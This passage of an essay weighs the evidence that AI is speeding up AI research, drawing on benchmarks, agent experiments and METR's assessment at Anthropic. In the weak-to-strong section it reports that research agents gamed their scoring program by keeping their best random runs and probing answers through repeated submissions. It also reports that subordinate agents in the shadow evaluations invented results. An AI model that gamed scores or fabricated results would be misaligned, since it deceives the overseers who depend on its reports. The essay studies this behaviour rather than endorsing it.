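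Forecasters also disagree about *λ*. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumed that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a *λ* of about 1.4. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, objects to both assumptions. Economists normally take *λ* to be at most 1, reasoning that extra researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.4 would need a special reason, such as new researchers being better than the old ones or making their colleagues more productive.

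Trammell himself objects that a single *λ* cannot hold for every number of researchers. However many engineers join a factory today, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before starting on the next. AI research also has steps that must happen in sequence. More computers allow more experiments to run at once, but only something like a faster chip shortens a single long experiment. A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

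He therefore adds a quantity that earlier models lacked. He calls it parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition is unchanged. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than the technology being researched, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate won't keep rising.

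Nobody knows which of these applies, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. AI agents have some advantages over people, since they can share code and experimental records without years of education and don't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects a large but one-time gain from these advantages.

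Naam thinks the evidence on groups of agents is already discouraging. He finds that larger groups often solve problems faster but can't solve much harder ones, and that the gains shrink quickly as the group grows. In the clearest results for larger teams, he writes, each tenfold increase in agents brings the same small gain as the last, or a smaller one. If so, multiplying researchers cannot sustain a loop in which every doubling of efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research.

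The most striking counterevidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field. Naam replies, fairly, that the number of agents doesn't show how much the last 9,000 contributed. But he also expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself, and this result makes it harder to assume that those breakthroughs must come from people. AI research still differs from mathematics in that a promising idea needs an experiment to test it, whereas a proof can be checked line by line.

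### Naam's estimate

In September 2026, before considering groups of agents, Naam estimated the strength of the self-improvement loop at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is barely self-sustaining. The loop would therefore have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He regards this as a tentative calculation from the best current data and stresses that better data could change it. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

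He finds diminishing returns in every area he examines. Each further increase in training or thinking time brings smaller gains. At OpenAI, the number of tokens (fragments of text) that models processed per researcher rose 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship were steady, each doubling of token use would lead to about 7% more experiments. This resembles the gap between production and progress that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in science, even though OpenAI has a strong incentive to close it.

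But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, so researchers might sensibly use AI to choose and design better ones rather than to run more. OpenAI's employees may also have used many of the tokens for work unrelated to experiments, or wasted them because tokens are cheap.

A deeper problem is that the loop is being estimated from a company in which people still direct the research. In the 100-day project, making AI ten times faster at its 80 days of work raised the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Someone who measured just that improvement would conclude that better AI hardly helps, and would be right until AI took over the other 20 days. People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it should both predict weak returns at this stage. Naam is right to reply that full automation would not abolish diminishing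 returns, but we can learn little from current data about how steep they would be once no human step was left.

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, called the case cogent but said it rests on a lot of assumptions. He was agnostic about an explosion and wondered how much the dispute matters, since AI is improving so fast without one. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* agrees with Naam that the loop weakens as it runs. It grants that models will become central to their own development and that the next few years may be destabilising, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

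A feedback loop that fades can still produce a lot of progress before it does. Suppose efficiency has been doubling once a year, and full automation suddenly makes research ten times faster. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 1, the company achieves almost six doublings in the first year, and makes 11 years' worth of progress in the nearly four years it takes to slow to its old pace. If *λ*/*β* is only 0.15, in the middle of Naam's range, the company achieves about four doublings before it returns to that pace, in a little over 13 months. Neither case is an intelligence explosion, but in both, the people who check the company's models would have roughly a year to do what they had expected to do in four.

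## Evidence on how much AI research AI can do

How much AI can speed up AI research depends on which parts of the work it can take over. Researchers have been testing this since 2024, mostly with tasks that a computer can score. AI now does very well on those tasks, but it still does badly in the few tests where experts judge the research itself.

### Three tests from 2024

METR built RE-Bench to compare AI agents with human experts at machine-learning engineering. It has seven problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip, and a program scores every solution. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents found decent solutions quickly but gained less than the experts did from extra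 time. METR cautioned that real research engineering is larger in scope than these problems, with vaguer goals and slower feedback.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tried to automate the whole research process. Its AI Scientist came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers about them. In 2025 the company submitted three papers by a second version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, where reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

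Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, doubt that results of this kind show much, because peer review at AI conferences is so erratic. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Papers are also cheap to generate. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and need not mention the rejections. Sakana did report how many papers it had submitted, so this last criticism hardly applies to it, but one good score at a workshop is still weak evidence.

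Kapoor, Narayanan and others built the third test, CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce the results of a published paper. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the paper's code, its data and a short file of notes, and has to work out what software to install. In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the tasks at this level.

The benchmark no longer separates the best agents from each other. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that the top agent solves all 39 tasks in a corrected version and that several others miss only one. They corrected the benchmark because 15 of the original tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading an answer already in the files. Nobody had noticed most of these problems while agents were too weak to run into them. Agents also scored highly on 19 new tasks, most of them from fields the benchmark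 had not covered, such as physics and engineering.

Two of their other findings help in interpreting later tests. The first is that scores depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. The same OpenAI model solved 51% of the tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another, so a low score may reflect the scaffold more than the model. The second is that agents are poor judges of their own work. A group of agents that succeeded 93% of the time estimated their chance of success at 32% on average, and were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. This does little harm when a program marks the answers, but a researcher who can't tell whether an experiment has worked doesn't know what to do next.

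### Time horizons from one hour to 27

Benchmarks like these wear out within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow progress over a longer period. METR's answer is the time horizon. It pays people with relevant expertise to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes people, *p* is the model's chance of completing it and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve is

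*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*,

where *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon gives even odds. Suppose *β* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours. The model then completes 80% of tasks that take people just under seven hours and 90% of tasks that take three hours, but only about a fifth of those that take 100 hours. The hours measure how difficult a task is for people. They are not the time the model spends on it, which is often much shorter.

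The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours and estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In 2024, experts given a full working day still did better than models on such tasks.

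Capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", as the second half of that report's title puts it, partly because METR ran out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so a model that completes nearly all of them could have almost any horizon beyond that. Measuring how long people take on longer tasks is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The newer set therefore includes tasks for which METR estimated the time people would need instead of measuring it. The 27-hour horizon rests partly on these estimates, and it comes from a different set of tasks than the one-hour horizon, which makes the growth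 between the two less certain.

Another reason is that long tasks less often have an answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that METR added to test judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

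In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's time horizons far exceed those AI achieves in real research. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, where the work is messier and the horizons are much shorter. He writes that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He is surely right that tasks with clear criteria for success are easier than most work. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because employees choose which tasks to give to AI. If they assign harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat while the models get much better.

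### Demonstrations with a score

In 2026 several groups let agents work on research problems for days at a time. Anthropic's experiment is the most informative because it includes a human comparison and a frank account of what went wrong. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses a problem from alignment research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the problem is a small-scale version of this in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to perform as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

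The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result with the method − result of the weak model) / (result with correct labels − result of the weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method with a PGR of 0.23 produces a strong model that is right about 65% of the time. With a PGR of 0.97, the strong model is right slightly more than 79% of the time.

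Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents proposed their own ideas, designed and ran experiments, and shared code and findings on a forum.

The comparison favored the agents. They had far more working hours than two people have in a week, and they had the human baseline to start from, since Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the agents' work as five *further* days. An AI company might not care about these advantages, because it can buy as many agent hours as it likes, but it would care more about whether the 0.97 result means what it appears to mean.

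The agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they wanted, and they exploited this in ways the team had not predicted. Some ran the same method from many random starting points and kept the run that scored highest. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a set of programming problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of using the weak model. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

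The agents had developed their ideas on examples of people's preferences between chatbot answers, so Wen and colleagues then tested the ideas on mathematics and programming. The best idea worked on both, while another worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the idea badly, and they may be right. The agents nearly solved the problem on small models but have not yet improved the training of a commercial one.

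When the agents chose their own starting points, they also soon converged on a few approaches, much as Trammell expects copies of one model to do. They improved faster and reached a higher score when the researchers gave each agent a different direction, though the directions were vague and the agents still had to find the specific ideas themselves.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released a much simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short training session, keeps the change if the result improves, and tries again. Karpathy chose the problem and a fixed measure of success, which is how well the small model predicts text. *Research loops*, by Saponati, reports that the original loop ran for about 80 steps and that others have since extended it to hundreds. In Saponati's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark,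 a model built for speed, did about as well over a short run as the newer GPT-5.5. Saponati expects the stronger model to pull ahead in longer runs. If the early result holds, success in a short loop depends more on the number of attempts than on the quality of each idea.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline by searching through a very large number of training set-ups. This is an advance in the engineering of small models, and anyone can verify it by timing the training run.

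In July the company Weco published what it called the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. Its system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffold of an automated experimenter, meaning its tools and instructions, and keeps the versions that score better on separate benchmarks. It does not change the underlying model. Kirgis and colleagues class this test and the other three as ones that a program can score.

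| Demonstration | Who chose the problem | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Anthropic's researchers | Share of the performance gap recovered | Two researchers, seven days |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy | How well a small model predicts text | The best version so far |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Organisers of a public contest | Time to train a small model to a set standard | A human baseline |
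| AIDE² | Weco | Results on separate benchmarks | Earlier versions of its own tools |

These cases already show an advanced form of delegation. In every case, people chose the problem and how to score the results, and the agents did nearly everything in between. In the first and third cases, the agents outperformed the people they competed with.

### Shadow evaluations

Most researchers work without a score, so they have to decide what evidence would answer their question and notice when an approach has failed. To test whether AI agents can do this, Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, invented the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, so the agent cannot look up the answer. The paper's original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it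 for a conference.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first is about whether a language model's personality can be treated as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. The paper's authors wanted an alarm that sounds when the incoming data have changed enough to reduce the model's accuracy, but not when the change is harmless. Each paper's authors wrote out their question without hinting at a promising approach.

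Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. It had to produce a paper worthy of a top AI conference. Beforehand, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
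| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The engineering went better than the collaborators had expected. Nine of the 11 who answered the question thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither agent did. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own initial ones. The agents also reported their failures honestly. Subordinate agents misstated or invented results five times, but the lead agent caught every case before the final draft.

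The agents' trouble began when their first ideas ran into difficulty. The personality agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, after small tests, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. It then argued that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could detect what its authors wanted, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap" from a handful of failed attempts. The agents had tested their ideas mostly on data they had made up or picked by hand.

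Both agents could ask other AI systems for reviews. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

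Two papers are a very small sample, and there were only five runs, including two pilots and one repeat. The graders are co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and that this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and released the full reviews and most of the agents' records. The graders also identified specific faults, such as the hand-picked data, which makes it hard to attribute the rejections to prejudice.

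The scaffold is a more serious worry because a bug in it made the agents restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other, losing some of their working memory each time. The CORE-Bench results show how much a scaffold can matter. The team therefore repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The model made most of the same mistakes, although it found realistic data. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, so a bigger budget might have helped in that run, unlike in the others. The team could not use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

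The study also lacks the human comparison that made RE-Bench informative, since no human researcher got the same question and the same six days. The original authors had worked for months, and a capable doctoral student might also have written a paper in a week that reviewers would reject. The agents' work fell well short of a good conference paper, but we can't conclude that it fell short of what a person would have done in the time. A person would probably not have given up on the best ideas on the first day, however.

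*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, from late 2026, had agents choose the question as well, and its results give a similar impression. Two AI models reviewed five of the resulting papers and gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Neither thought any of the papers was clearly good enough for the main programme of a conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged that a reader could partly predict the paper's main answer from the design of the experiment. AI reviews are weaker evidence than reviews by human experts, but in the shadow evaluations the AI reviewers were, if anything, too generous.

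### A lasting barrier or a lag

The best reason to expect a lasting barrier to automating AI research is that reinforcement learning needs a score, and AI has improved fastest on tasks where developers could provide one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up similarly. A research direction takes far longer to judge than a program, and if it fails, researchers may disagree about why.

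Better optimisation also increases the need for good judgement. The better an agent is at raising a score, the more thoroughly it exploits any flaw in how the score is measured. Anthropic's agents exploited such flaws. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents cannot game. METR asked models to design evaluations and got no useful results. If this continues, people will keep doing a part of AI research that becomes more important as AI improves at the rest.

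Kirgis and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to fix their own experiment with AI. They gave Fable 5 the records of the pilot runs and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which is close to the mistake it was supposed to correct.

People who expect only a lag can answer that open-ended work could be given a score. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations recognised bad research that the agents could not avoid producing. When a model is better at judging work than at doing it, developers can use its judgements as the score and train on them. Kirgis and colleagues raise both this possibility and the main doubt about it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and nobody knows whether these reviewers could have recognised a good paper.

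*Into the Unknown* (2026) has AI agents write follow-ups to published papers and grades the results against criteria drawn up in advance. The original authors then read the follow-ups without knowing which agent wrote which, and the researchers compare the authors' judgements with the grades. Objections that the criteria missed can become new criteria. Where this works, a developer can use open-ended research as a training task. However, an agent trained this way may learn to satisfy the criteria without doing better research, which is the kind of gaming that Anthropic's team saw.

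AI may also be able to do research with less judgement. Wen and colleagues suggest that research taste may matter less than trying many different things, and several directions they had expected to fail worked well for their agents. Trying many things is a plausible substitute for taste when an experiment takes under two hours, as theirs did. It is much less plausible for a training run that occupies a company's computers for months, because somebody has to choose which run to do.

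The record so far favours the view that AI's weaknesses in research are temporary. In 2024, agents did worse than people on tasks that took more than a working day, which could have looked like a fundamental limit. Two years later, the best models complete about half of the checkable tasks that take people 27 hours. Most of the collaborators on the shadow evaluations underestimated the agents' engineering, even though they were experts in AI. The pilot runs, which used a model without extended reasoning, produced worse papers than the main runs, so more thinking helped. AI's results in mathematics also make it hard to argue that training on checkable problems cannot produce original ideas.

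I think most of the failures in the shadow evaluations will prove temporary. Forgetting a page limit, losing track of time and leaving money unspent look like ordinary faults of agents that work for days, and developers have strong reasons to fix them. I am less confident about the agents' failure to start again with a better idea. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether it came from a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a first conclusion. Cotra had expected something like it when she guessed that agents left to themselves would get stuck. We can't tell how fast this is improving from one set of results from the summer of 2026, and the main evidence of a trend so far is the improvement METR reports on tasks that are hard to score.

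The normal-technology view could hold even if AI's inability to do open-ended research is only temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed to concede failure only if strong AGI is in use by about the end of 2035. If AI takes 12 years to learn to do open-ended research, their forecast can survive. If it takes three, the forecast will depend on one of their other bottlenecks. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that there may be more bottlenecks, including some that nobody has noticed because they are not yet slowing progress. Their example is energy for data centres, which few people worried about until companies began to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them. This is a fair reading of the history, but the prediction is hard to refute, since anyone can respond to the removal of one bottleneck by predicting another.

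Self-improvement may also not need open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents can already speed up work with a clear score, such as making AI systems cheaper and faster to run. The usual model of an accelerating loop is about this kind of efficiency. If small, measurable gains were enough to keep such a loop going, the agents' failure to write a good conference paper would hardly matter. Kapoor and Narayanan do not believe that these gains can lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. They may be right, especially if the largest gains come from new kinds of model that nobody finds by adjusting the old ones. But they say it remains to be seen whether open-ended research is on the critical path, and no test has yet measured how much of the progress at a leading AI company depends on it.

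## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up the AI companies

An AI company can hand much of its work to AI without producing better models any sooner. Figures from inside these companies measure three different things: the share of code that AI writes, the productivity of researchers, and the pace at which models improve. People often quote one as if it were another. If AI writes 90% of an engineer's code but she spends all the time she saves checking it, her productivity has not changed. Even if her productivity doubles, the models will improve less than twice as fast if her experiments still have to wait for free computers. The dispute over self-improvement is about the pace at which models improve, which is much the hardest of the three to measure.

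### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) gives the most detailed figures on code. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

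The number of lines of code each engineer merges per day has also grown. It was constant from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many. If engineers had typed a fifth of those lines themselves, each would have written 1.6 times as much as in 2024, which is hard to believe. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's work, and that the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generate automatically. Claude's real share is therefore probably well above 80%.

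Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and it counted a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session could therefore count as a success because the user failed to notice a mistake.

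People at Anthropic cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review now holds up the work, much as the 20 slow days came to take up most of the time in the 100-day project. In response, the company has Claude check every proposed change before it is merged. It calculates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

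Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so Claude did not free up four years of anyone's time to work on better models.

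Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to publish impressive figures. But it published these figures with unusually frank caveats, in an article that argues for having the option to slow AI development.

### What researchers gain from it

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It considered the results little evidence of the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions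 were coarse, the framing was flawed, and it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions.

METR had a good reason to distrust such answers. In a trial in early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Willison, a software developer, reports that they took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed after the study that it had cut their time by 20%. The confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but the developers were probably wrong even about the direction of the effect. Willison suspected that learning to use the tools well takes much longer than people usually suppose.

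METR repeated this experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026, though people still cite the earlier result as if it described AI today. Dubach reports that 57 developers did more than 800 tasks, and that using AI reduced the time needed by an estimated 18% for returning participants and 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals still include a slowdown.

The new trial also lost tasks and participants in a way that the old one largely had not. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, though it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of these losses. AI probably helps most with the missing tasks and people, and METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the speed-up.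 *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds a 6% speed-up over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most.

METR concludes that developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much more. It has had to change the design, because a trial of this kind works only while people are willing to do without the tool, and so stops working as the tool becomes important. None of the developers in either trial had the models that Anthropic's staff were using by the spring of 2026.

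METR (2026) has since turned to surveys, which it calls flawed but useful. It asks respondents separately how much faster they work with AI and how much more value they produce. The two answers can differ widely. For example, someone might use AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart may not have been worth even an hour of work.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who writes only for himself and has colleagues who disagree, tries to avoid self-reports altogether by calculating productivity from the amount of code. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI gives them no help with anything else. In the simplest economic model, if code output rises by a factor *M* and coding took a fraction *β* of the time, productivity rises by a factor of

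*M*^*β*.

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, researchers become about 2.8 times as productive. This estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about results. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else a researcher does.

| σ | How much faster each hour of coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Productivity |
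|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will code nearly all day, so the same output requires a much smaller gain per hour. The two effects almost cancel when output has risen about eightfold, but would cancel less closely for a much larger or smaller increase.

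The calculation is less robust to bad code. In METR's first trial, ten of the developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed piece of work when they used it. If Claude is wordy to the same degree, Anthropic's real increase is closer to 4.5 times. Kwa gets a productivity gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times after also allowing for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code. However, he doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025. Output per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. He also admits that researchers may write code of little value because coding has become fun. His central estimate is about 2.5 times.

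His estimate could be too low if AI also helps with the rest of the job, and Anthropic has tried to measure one part of that. Favaro and Clark's article describes 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher chose a bad next step. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for a second opinion, but a researcher who always took its advice would often do worse.

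Higher productivity among researchers may speed up research by a smaller factor, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power held constant, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make research go about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires them to be 3.5 times as productive. Eight times as much code therefore corresponds to research going about 1.7 times as fast. The exponents are a guess, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling.

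### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By the autumn, METR was able to look at the models, so nobody had to infer the pace from lines of code. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

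METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It could include models that the public has never seen, which it dated by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, whose training finished between July and October 2026. METR worked from records and did not try the models itself.

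The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though not everyone on the METR team agreed.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
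| Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The figure of 1.7 comes from Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the newer models account for the difference. These later models make it harder to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, though someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

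The wide range of estimates across methods is more troubling than the confidence interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. An index of ability has no natural unit like a metre or a second, so whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points in the middle depends on how the index's designers space the tasks. The claim that one year's progress was twice another's depends on the same spacing.

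METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Which explanation is right matters because a pace of 1.4 is within ordinary fluctuation for a fast-moving field, while a pace of 1.9 is harder to explain that way.

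The index also measures only work that a program or a language model can grade. The shadow evaluations showed that agents can excel at such work and still write research papers that experts reject. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, so they distinguish less and less between its best models.

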